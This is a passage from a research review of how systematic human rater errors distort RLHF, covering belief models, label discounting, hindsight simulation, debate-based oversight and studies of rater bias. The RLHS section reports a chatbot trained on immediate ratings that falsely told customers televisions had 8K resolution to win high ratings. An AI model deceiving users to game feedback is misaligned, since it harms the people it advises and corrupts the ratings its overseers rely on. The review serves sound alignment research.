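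But that developer has to infer three weights instead of two, so they need at least one more informative comparison. In general, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Adding features makes a model more likely to cover the rater's, but harder to make complete. A model with the single feature "goodness" could represent any rater, but the developer would already have to know how good every trajectory was to specify it.

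To obtain enough features, Lang and Forré propose adapting a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to supply both the ontology and the feature beliefs. They draw on research with sparse autoencoders, which they describe as linear maps from a language model's internal representations to concepts people can interpret. If raters' concepts are linear functions of these representations, a developer could fit weights directly to the representations without listing the concepts. Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary and do not test it.

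The feature beliefs look like the harder part to model. A language model may represent whether a proof is correct, but a belief model also needs to represent whether a particular rater would think so, and the same linear translation must work for both. A developer also couldn't confirm directly that this model covers the rater's belief model, since that would require knowing the rater's features and beliefs. The main theory also assumes that the developer has raters' numerical judgements, though an appendix extends it to comparisons under an extra condition on the model.

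### Beliefs about what an agent can do

Raters may also be wrong about how capable an agent is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who sees both drives go well may prefer the short road, expecting the trained car to drive that well every time. If the trained car is less skilled, training it on this preference may cause it to drive off the cliff.

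They propose a preference model that includes these expectations. Each action has an advantage, the amount by which it is better than what the agent would do on average in the same situation. The rater calculates this by assuming that the agent will afterwards behave as they expect. If A₁ and A₂ are the total advantages in two clips, with later steps discounted, then

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(α(A₁ − A₂))

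where α has the same role as β. The best belief for a rater to hold is the one whose labels lead to the best trained policy. If the agent will never be perfect, that may not be the belief that it is.

Dandekar and colleagues bound the cost of a mistaken belief. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained policy's average return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the loss could be ten times δ, because the agent may keep returning to that state. The proof assumes labels without noise, a separate choice for every state, and training that respects every label.

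For several misjudgements, the paper uses the same bound with the largest δ, but this bound is too small when two of them concern the same state. Suppose the best action is worth 1 and another is worth 0. If the rater underestimates the first by 0.6 and overestimates the second by 0.6, the best action appears to be worth 0.4 and the other 0.6. The agent then chooses the worse action and loses 1, although neither misjudgement is larger than 0.6. Doubling the largest δ would cover such cases.

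They also trained agents on labels from simulated raters in a grid with a goal and two cliffs. Agents took random steps at a fixed rate, and raters assumed a rate that could be wrong. Accurate assumptions gave the best result at three of the four rates. When agents took no random steps, the average return was 7.92 with raters who assumed this, and between 1.71 and 3.49 with raters who expected random steps. When half of an agent's steps were random, the average return was −7.36 with raters who assumed the correct rate, compared with −8.45 with raters who assumed no random steps. The exception was a rate of 10%, where raters who wrongly assumed no random steps produced better agents than raters who knew the true rate (3.11 against 1.47).

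To test whether such beliefs influence real people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error. After attention checks, 146 participants remained, and the researchers randomly removed a few to leave 46 in each group.

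Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more strongly than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

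The result suggests that beliefs about an agent can bias labels in a consistent direction. A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general, though participants who saw it wrote more negative comments about the car's skills. The study did not measure how likely participants thought another crash was, so it lacks the numbers a belief model needs.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend improving raters' beliefs before they label, by telling them about an agent's known limitations or showing them recordings of its current behaviour. They warn that the recordings must be representative, because a developer could manipulate the labels by leaving out the agent's failures. Recordings can correct a rater's general impression of an agent, but they do not show which of its answers are wrong.

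## Discounting doubtful labels, or changing what raters judge

A developer who doesn't know what raters believed may still be able to tell which labels look doubtful and give them less weight. Another option is to keep the learning rule unchanged and ask raters to judge something easier, such as the consequences of an answer or one small step of an argument. Both methods require some outside knowledge of where raters go wrong, or how often, but not a full model of what raters believe.

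### A separate β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, replace the usual fixed β with one for each comparison. A language model acts as judge. It reads the question, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = σ(k(θ − D))

β is close to 1 when D is well below the threshold θ and close to 0 when D is well above it, and k sets how sharp the change is. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a D of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives a β of 0.05.

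D describes the answer the rater chose, not the question. In one puzzle, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more likely than the first. A label for the second answer should get a low β, while a label for the first should keep a high one.

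The method depends on this detail because neither a fixed β nor one that varies only by question can reverse an order. In a small test on BRU, a set of 205 questions, a β based only on the question led to 9.4% correct answers, about the same as a fixed β (9.9%). Scoring the chosen answer instead led to 54.6%.

The main experiment used CogBias, a set of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases designed to trigger 29 biases. The researchers reduced each case to its least biased and most biased options. They had no human labels for these pairs, so they imitated biased raters by marking the biased option as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They then fitted a reward model to these labels and used its scores to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model.

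The model trained with a variable β chose the correct option 67.6% of the time. Training on the same labels with β fixed at 1 reduced accuracy from 42.4% before fine-tuning to about 1.8%, and other fixed values did no better. The variable β also did better at other ratios of biased to correct labels. With equal numbers of each, accuracy was 82.7% with the variable β and 47.9% with the fixed one. With five biased labels for every correct one, accuracy was 53.5% with the variable β and 1.8% with the fixed one.

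### What the judge has to recognise

The gains depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For 21 of the 29 biases, the judge identified the more biased of two answers over 85% of the time, and the variable β improved accuracy on each of these by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed β. For four others, the judge was right less than 55% of the time, and accuracy rose by at most 1 point.

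Horter and colleagues also report that the method tolerates a noisy judge. They added noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time. On average, β still favored correct labels when the judge was right by more than it favored biased labels when the judge was wrong. But this test only compared values of β and did not retrain any models. The results for each type of bias are better evidence, and they show almost no gain when the judge's accuracy is near chance.

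Even with the accurate judge, the method needed a small set of verified answers to find the direction of the error, as in the earlier correction for plausibility. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and inverted those scores. They also chose k and θ by how well the method separated correct from biased preferences on a validation set, which again requires known answers. Twenty examples are enough to find the direction if the judge is usually right or usually wrong. But a judge that is right 55% of the time would score below half on 20 examples about one time in four, and inverting its scores would then make them worse.

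A judge that shares the raters' bias does more harm than one that guesses, because it gives wrong labels a high β and may give correct ones a low β. If it assigns 0.95 to wrong labels and 0.05 to correct ones, a three-to-one majority of wrong labels starts with 57 times as much influence as the correct minority. Adding more judges does not help if they all make the same mistake.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that language models pick up human biases in training. They expect models to be better at recognising a bias than at avoiding it, because the training data should contain descriptions of biases. This is plausible for textbook fallacies such as the one in the Linda problem, but less so when raters prefer a wrong answer because they cannot check it. Their choice may not resemble any known fallacy, and a model that could check the answer could provide the label itself.

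### Weighting the gap or the loss

Although Horter and colleagues describe β as reducing the weight of suspect labels, their loss for each comparison is

−log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

so β multiplies the reward gap. A literal weight w would multiply the loss instead, giving −w · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Multiplying the gap by β and multiplying the loss by w favour the same answer when a pair receives conflicting labels. At a gap of zero, each label contributes a gradient of size β/2 or w/2. If there are three wrong labels for every correct one, both versions favour the correct answer when its labels have more than three times the weight of the wrong ones. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the fitted gap in favour of the correct answer is about 2.5 when β multiplies the gap and 1.85 when w multiplies the loss. Without weighting, it would be −1.1.

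Lowering the loss weight and lowering β have different effects once the reward model has learned the mistake. Suppose the model scores a wrong answer 5 points ahead. Another wrong label with a loss weight of 0.05 has almost no further effect, because the model already predicts it. If β is 0.05 instead, the lead of 5 counts as only 0.25 in the loss, as if the model were still unsure of the label. The label then pushes the model towards the wrong answer about 65 times as strongly as it would with the loss weight.

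Multiplying the gap by a small β can enlarge the error it is meant to discount. Suppose 65% of raters choose the wrong answer, and a cautious judge gives every label on that pair a β of 0.1, whichever answer it favours. The best-fitting gap in favour of the wrong answer grows from 0.62 to 6.2, because under the formula a β this low means raters choose almost at random, and they would reach a 65% majority only if one answer were far better. Multiplying the loss by 0.1 instead would leave the gap for this pair at 0.62 and reduce the pair's influence on the rest of the reward model. Brief training limits the problem, and Horter and colleagues made only three passes through the CogBias data.

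A β that depends on the choice also no longer describes how people choose, so although it works for training in these experiments, it is not an estimate of anyone's rationality. If the true gap is 1 and β is 0.95 for the correct choice but 0.05 for the wrong one, the formula gives the two choices probabilities of 72% and 49%, which add up to more than 100%.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) multiply each comparison's loss by a weight. They infer each rater's reliability from agreement with the other raters, rather than asking a judge, and use it to estimate which answer people really preferred. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree get more weight. With equally reliable raters, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51.

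They tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. The method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on the benchmark Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%, and most of the gain remained without the weights (45.4%). These improvements are modest and come from data in which raters really disagreed. They provide little evidence about mistakes that raters share, because the method gives the highest weight to unanimous votes, even for a plausible wrong answer.

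### Silencing a label and reversing it

β in Horter and colleagues' formula never falls below zero, however unreliable the judge rates a label. A label can therefore raise the chosen answer's reward relative to the other answer's or have no effect, but it cannot lower it. If every rater chooses a plausible wrong answer, discounting can at most remove their labels. The rewards for that pair then depend on what the network has learned from other pairs. If plausible answers were usually better in the pairs raters could check, the network may still rank the wrong answer first.

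With a negative β, a vote for B would count as a vote for A. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a single β, which ranges from 1 for a reliable rater, through 0 for one who clicks at random, to −1 for one who tends to pick the worse item. Its algorithm estimates the β values and the rewards together, without verified answers.

Fitting one β per rater can expose a hostile minority, because its choices run against everyone else's. But if most raters share a mistake, the labels look the same as if the majority were right and the minority hostile, because flipping the signs of all the βs and all the rewards together leaves every choice probability unchanged. A single β also cannot describe a rater who is right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones.

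*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn by asking people to compare trajectories, divides β further, giving each feature its own value on each question. A value of zero means the person ignored that feature when choosing.

This could help in the earlier example, where raters took polish as a sign of correctness on a hard question and standard learning scored the polished wrong answer 0.8 above the plain right one. If the developer sets the β for correctness to zero on that question, the learner estimates that polish is worth 0.8 and, from the easy question, that correctness is worth 2. It then scores the plain right answer 1.2 above the polished wrong one.

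The learner still wrongly infers that raters like polish, but it ranks the answers correctly. The developer needed to know only that raters could not judge correctness on the hard question, not what they believed about it. But this approach, like the belief model, requires features that record which answers are actually correct.

### Severe raters and shared mistakes

Researchers in educational testing have long had to adjust for examiners who mark more harshly than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of their methods, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale. In this model, the log-odds that an output gets a score of k instead of k − 1 are

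q − d − s − t

Here q is the output's quality, d is how demanding the criterion is, and s is the rater's severity. The last term, t, is specific to the rater and the score, and captures habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale.

In the data, 15 people gave 6,312 ratings to summaries from 19 sources, including several language models. T5 had the highest raw average of the models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above T5 and above summaries written by people. The raters who had scored the new top-ranked model were unusually severe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present this as a proof of concept and did not compare the new ranking with an independent measure of quality. They also fitted a separate model for each source, so the adjusted scores may not be on a common scale.

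The model can separate a rater's severity from an answer's quality because raters score some of the same answers differently. It cannot distinguish real quality from credit that every rater gives to a fluently written error, because both raise q in the same way. Severity doesn't affect pairwise comparisons, since a harsh rater lowers both answers' scores by the same amount.

Evaluators can instead distort comparisons by favouring one kind of answer. Shejole and colleagues' BARP model gives each evaluator a bias for or against particular groups of items. Disagreements between evaluators show who is more biased towards a group, but not how strong everyone's bias is, just as comparisons alone could not show how much weight raters gave to plausibility.

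### Judging after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives every label full weight and changes what raters see before they judge. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the conversation immediately, but its real value depends on whether the television suits them. An immediate rating relies on the customer's prediction, which the chatbot has just influenced, so training on these ratings favours chatbots that raise expectations. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater judges after seeing a simulation of what the customer does next and how it turns out.

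Their theorem says that raters who see enough of the consequences will choose almost as they would if they saw all of them. Let N be the number of steps that raters see, let γ be the factor by which each later step counts for less, and let every step's reward lie between r_min and r_max. The probability that a rater prefers one outcome to another is then within the range

σ(β(ΔR ± γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)))

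where ΔR is the difference in return. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the margin around ΔR is 9 when raters see no further steps, 1.1 when they see 20 and 0.05 when they see 50.

The proof bounds only the total reward from the steps that raters don't see. It assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula for everything they do see, so it covers mistakes about the future but not, for example, a preference for confident answers. It also does not cover errors in the simulation. For those, Liang and colleagues argue separately that a chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by misdescribing a product if the simulator has no access to the conversation. That removes one incentive to mislead, but the chatbot could still gain by steering customers towards products that the simulator overrates.

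In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the customers had to ask about them. A customer who bought a product without the feature they needed got a utility of −1, and one who bought nothing got 0. A customer who bought a suitable product got a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the raters and the outcomes.

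Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings produced a chatbot with an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average true utility of −0.71. In one conversation it claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. Training on ratings made after the simulated outcome lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. Using the much smaller Llama-2-7B to simulate outcomes still gave a utility of 0.12, so the method did not depend on an especially accurate simulator.

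Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, each trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
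| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely distinguished a chatbot that served people badly from one that served them well, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the better one. However, these participants evaluated the finished chatbots, while simulated raters provided the training labels.

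The shop was a favourable setting because a table recorded the truth about every product, and buyers discovered any false claim about the feature that mattered. Showing consequences helps less when the simulator cannot determine whether an answer is right. Liang and colleagues also expect simple simulations to miss complicated effects that unfold over many stages. People who bought nothing received no further information, so even in hindsight they would not learn that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

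### Letting a debater overwrite some answers

If a question has no consequences that a simulator can show, developers can try to break it into smaller questions that people can answer. In debate, two AI systems argue about a claim and narrow their dispute until a person has to judge only one small part of it. Developers hope that a debate between skilled debaters will lead to the same verdict as having people judge every branch of the argument, which would take far more work.

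This still depends on people judging the small questions well. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors to average out over training, but worry about systematic ones. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of that paper, proposed a way to tolerate some systematic errors without knowing where they are. His *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions.

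In a debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a rule that picks out up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever a person is asked one of those questions during the debate, Bob can replace their answer with one of his choice. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

Because Bob chooses which answers to overwrite, the protocol is designed for the most damaging errors that the limit allows. It does not depend on mistakes cancelling out. However, Alice may lose when she is right, because an argument that depends on one human answer Bob can overwrite fails even if the person answered correctly. She needs enough independent support that Bob cannot overwrite it all.

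Bob's rule covers too many questions to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters see the claim but before they argue about it. Cliff decides whether Bob may overwrite the answer to each question, starting afresh from the saved copy each time. The organisers can also give Cliff a random sample of questions to check that he does not select too many. Irving acknowledges that Cliff might need to have worked out a lot in advance.

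### How anyone could know ε

In a comment on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε. Many of the questions that people would face in these debates have no known correct answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes answer more accurately, which would provide some information about ε if developers knew which distribution of questions to sample. Otherwise, Irving suggested raising ε until the protocol stopped making useful progress on the task, then lowering it slightly.

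The first suggestion measures how often ordinary judges disagree with careful ones, so it misses any mistake that both make. The second shows how much error the protocol can tolerate and still be useful, but not how often people err. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and the protocol stops working above 2%, tuning would settle just below 2%, and the guarantee would be unsupported. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing", but thought developers would have to set many safety parameters this way.

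Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare people's judgements with known answers. They warn that the results may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers, and say it is unclear how low the rate of systematic error must be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their argument.

Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's interference. Suppose the questions ask whether computer programs ever stop running, and the debate concerns one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the questions are relevant to that program, so Bob could overwrite every relevant answer without exceeding the limit. If ε is 1% and there are a million equally likely questions, he can overwrite 10,000 answers, which may be more than the argument uses. Irving's reply did not address this case.

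The problem arises because ε is a fraction of some distribution of questions, and the proposal does not specify which one. Irving contrasts the questions people normally receive with those trained debaters end up asking them. People might be right about 99% of ordinary questions while debaters steer most disputes into the other 1%. Developers could instead measure ε on the debaters' questions, which they can observe. But this requires assuming that people are right about nearly all the questions skilled debaters choose to ask, which is a much stronger assumption.

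Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, count errors within a single computation. One AI system, rather than two debaters, tries to prove to a verifier that a computation involving human answers produced the claimed output. The computation is robust if changing up to a fraction ε of those answers would never change its output. The verifier can then check a sample. In the most efficient version, the number of human answers it needs is proportional to 1/ε, regardless of how many the full computation uses. Errors in all the relevant answers, as in Dai's example, would exceed the limit ε.

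Developers would still have to design computations that are robust in this sense. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing may help if a mistake depends on the wording, but a majority vote helps only if most people would answer correctly.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate and of single-prover protocols treat human judgements as correct by definition. In its own protocol, a person carries out a series of checks and may make mistakes. The guarantee therefore depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application.

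Better protocols can't remove the need for such facts about people. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol for problems whose answers are sufficiently stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the inputs don't change them. It proves that no protocol can do better on any of these problems without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements.

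## Whether real raters err at random or in a direction

All the proposed repairs depend on facts about raters, such as how often they prefer the worse answer and whether their mistakes favour the same kind of answer. The evidence on real raters is mixed. They often contradict themselves, which may be mostly noise, and they resist some superficial features that reward models score highly. The clearest evidence that raters err in one direction comes from studies in which people judged AI answers to questions they could not easily check.

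### Error, taste and disagreement

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about a day trip. Answer A is brief and correct. Answer B describes the sights in detail but gives a wrong departure time for the train. If 65 raters choose B, there are at least three possible reasons. They may not have noticed the wrong time. They may have noticed it but cared more about the sights. Or the raters may want different things, with 65 tourists choosing the sights and 35 commuters choosing the correct timetable.

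Only the raters who missed the wrong time made an error. They would change their choice if they learned of it, so their labels don't reflect what they want. Raters who knew about the mistake and still liked B would keep their choice, and a developer who "corrected" their labels would be overruling their taste. The tourists and commuters would also keep theirs, but their disagreement causes a different problem. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so a 65% share for B produces a fitted gap of 0.62 whether everyone mildly prefers B or two groups have strong and opposite preferences.

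Researchers could separate these cases by telling raters the truth and asking again, but preference datasets rarely include such follow-ups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write that the data usually contain prompts, answers and choices, often with timestamps and sometimes with rater identities. The datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what the rater had just been reading. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that sustained stress shifts many raters' judgements in the same direction, which averaging would not correct, but they have no data from raters.

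Without such records, the same disagreement can be interpreted in different ways. *PluriHarms* (2026) collects people's ratings of how harmful prompts are and treats their disagreement as a difference in perspective. Predictions tailored to each person were more accurate than predictions based on consensus, so the differences were not all random. But a person's consistent mistakes are just as predictable as their values. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), raters' agreement about which speaker was more persuasive was only 0.188, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes this to subjectivity rather than noise and reports that the overall rankings were stable, but averaging over random mistakes would also produce stable rankings.

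### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where the same person gave different scores to nearly identical material. They used PRISM, where people scored AI answers, and PluriHarms, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By that measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In a wider count of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

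Contradictions like these may cancel out across raters or shift the average in one direction, as two pairs of prompts in PluriHarms show. One pair asks in two ways how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the other how to reverse-engineer an app. In each pair, between 22% and 24% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points. For the app, these changes nearly cancelled, and the average harm ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted ratings in one direction. But a single researcher judged the prompts in each pair equivalent, and raters may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and suppressing an automatic shutdown.

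Ghafouri and colleagues base their main claim about direction on another measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. Raters with a below-median ratio, whom they call more consistent, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the others. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is skewed towards permissive judgements rather than being symmetric noise.

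They also report that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6. They report that filtering also flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, based on simulations that drew five raters at a time and checked whether most of them gave a score above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only consistent raters were drawn and for 11 when only inconsistent raters were drawn. Small groups will sometimes disagree by chance about prompts near the threshold, so a randomly chosen half would be a useful comparison.

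The correlation may not reflect mistakes. Suppose a theme contains five harmless prompts and five dangerous ones. A careful rater scores each harmless prompt 10 and each dangerous one 90, for an average of 50. A rater who reacts only to the topic scores all ten at 90. The second rater appears perfectly consistent and much stricter, although the first judged the prompts better. Random answers could also contribute to the correlation, because someone who picks numbers at random averages about 50, which looks permissive on prompts that others score at 70.

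There is no independent measure of how harmful these prompts are, so we can't tell from the results which raters were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Consistency checks can find labels that people hold weakly, as Wu's choice-blindness experiment did, but they miss a rater who makes the same mistake every time.

### Padding, lists and jargon

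Changing one feature of an answer while keeping the rest the same is a more direct way to look for bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They prepared 100 pairs for each feature. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, and online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the rest. Each pair was decided by the majority of three votes.

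People preferred the longer answer 33.7% of the time, compared with an average of 60.1% for four reward models. They preferred the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. People preferred lists about as often as the reward models, which chose them 89.5% of the time.

These results are evidence against the idea that superficial features generally mislead raters. They don't test whether raters prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one, because the rewriting was meant to keep the content the same. The way the versions were written also made some features easy to reject. GPT-4o wrote the jargon versions for specialists and the alternatives for a general audience, and it lengthened answers without adding information. Raters who dislike such padding may still prefer a longer answer that seems more thorough.

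Ordinary preference data showed a different pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, which they treat as human choices. When only one answer contained a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. They suggest that people notice a feature more easily in isolation than in ordinary answers, where it occurs alongside other differences. For example, technical answers might also tend to be more accurate, so a reward model could learn to favour jargon from raters who were right to choose those answers. A bias in the learned reward therefore does not prove that the raters were biased.

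People may be swayed more by a confident tone than by padding. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also affected which errors they marked. Overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy, which is closer to the mistake critics have in mind.

### References as a sign of quality

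Citations are a useful test because they can make an answer look reliable without supporting what it says. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users comparing answers from search-enabled AI systems favoured answers with more citations, including citations that were irrelevant to the claims beside them. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports an even stronger tendency in votes on literature reviews, where a clear lead in the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect".

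Researchers who judged answers about scientific literature were more discerning. *SciArena* (2025) found that they favoured answers with supporting citations and penalised irrelevant citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its lead in the number of citations grew by one standard deviation, and rose by 1.8 points with the same increase in the diversity of its sources. The raters had access to the cited sources, which may explain why they did not reward quantity alone.

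In *Plausibility as Failure*, a small study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), evaluators made such mistakes despite their expertise and access to sources. Three members of the research team evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, and two others analysed the answers and the evaluations. The evaluators tended to take dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or did not exist. One question was about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that the charter did not exist but then speculated about what had changed, and no evaluator reported the problem.

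The study describes how such mistakes can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. All the evaluators and analysts were also authors on the paper, and the last round used questions designed to mislead. The mistakes did not all favour impressive answers. The evaluators sometimes criticised correct answers with credible sources, and they gave one answer about train times the lowest, middle and highest possible scores for relevance.

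### Judging answers that experts have checked

None of these studies compared raters' choices with a full set of verified answers, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues did in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and most participants lacked the expertise to choose between them unaided.

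In the first experiment, 192 online workers answered four questions each, then discussed them with an AI system that had been right about three of the four when asked directly. The conversations moved people towards the AI's original answer, whether or not it was correct. Someone who began 50% confident in that answer would have moved to about 82% on average if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. Participants' final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the AI's original answer. Those who first read arguments for both sides moved less and were more accurate when the AI was wrong.

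The second experiment gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, though confidence rose more when the answers were right. The same happened in the group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

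Some initial trust was reasonable, since the AI was usually right. The increase in confidence after research is stronger evidence of systematic error, because people who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer as they learned more. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. This could raise their confidence in a wrong answer that contains many true statements.

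Participants' overall accuracy was about 74%, and a separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help averaged 73%. Raters with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, so a rater who always agreed with it would be right 75% of the time but accept all 12 wrong answers. A rater who was right 73% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4's, would accept only about three. The real participants did not defer completely, but their labels would still have been more likely to reward GPT-4's mistakes than their accuracy alone suggests.

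These participants judged whether an answer was right, whereas raters in preference learning usually compare two outputs. If both come from AI systems, trusting AI favours neither. The experiments also didn't vary how persuasive the answers were. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) comes closer to doing that. People rated how plausible each answer to a question was, with or without an AI-written argument in its favour. The arguments raised the average rating of wrong answers and lowered that of right ones, which narrowed the gap between them but didn't reverse it. The paper suggests that ratings of right answers fell because arguing for something obvious made it seem merely plausible.

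### How much a small bias matters

Defenders of the noise model can reply that many of the measured biases are too small to matter much. The larger of the two citation effects that Hou and colleagues found was 3.5 percentage points, which at an even split is equivalent to a reward gap of 0.14. A bias of that size would reverse the order of two answers only when the better one's true lead was below 0.14, and raters would choose that answer at most 53.5% of the time without the bias.

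Some surface features also indicate quality. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and an answer that draws on several sources may be better researched. Raters who cannot check everything will do better using these clues than ignoring them. In the earlier calculation, a bias towards plausible answers reversed fewer pairs when those answers tended to be better.

But an average effect can be small because most comparisons are easy. A feature might have no influence on nine comparisons in ten and shift the tenth by 35 percentage points, which also averages 3.5. In that tenth comparison, a better answer that would have won 60% of the time would now win 25%. Hou and colleagues' raters could consult the sources, so the small effects they found are weak evidence about comparisons where checking is impractical. Recchia and colleagues studied harder questions and found errors that leaned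 more clearly in one direction, but no one has established how common such questions are in ordinary preference data.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test directly whether raters err at random or in a direction by varying correctness and plausibility independently. They would need questions that experts can answer reliably but ordinary raters cannot quickly check. For each question, they would write a right and a wrong answer, each in a plain and a polished version that differ only in style.

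The most informative comparison is between a plain right answer and a polished wrong one. If the noise model is correct and raters want correct answers, the right answer should win more than half the time on every kind of question. If raters chose the wrong answer 55% of the time, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. Researchers would have to report easy and hard questions separately, because if most questions were easy, the combined result could hide a preference for wrong answers on the hard ones.

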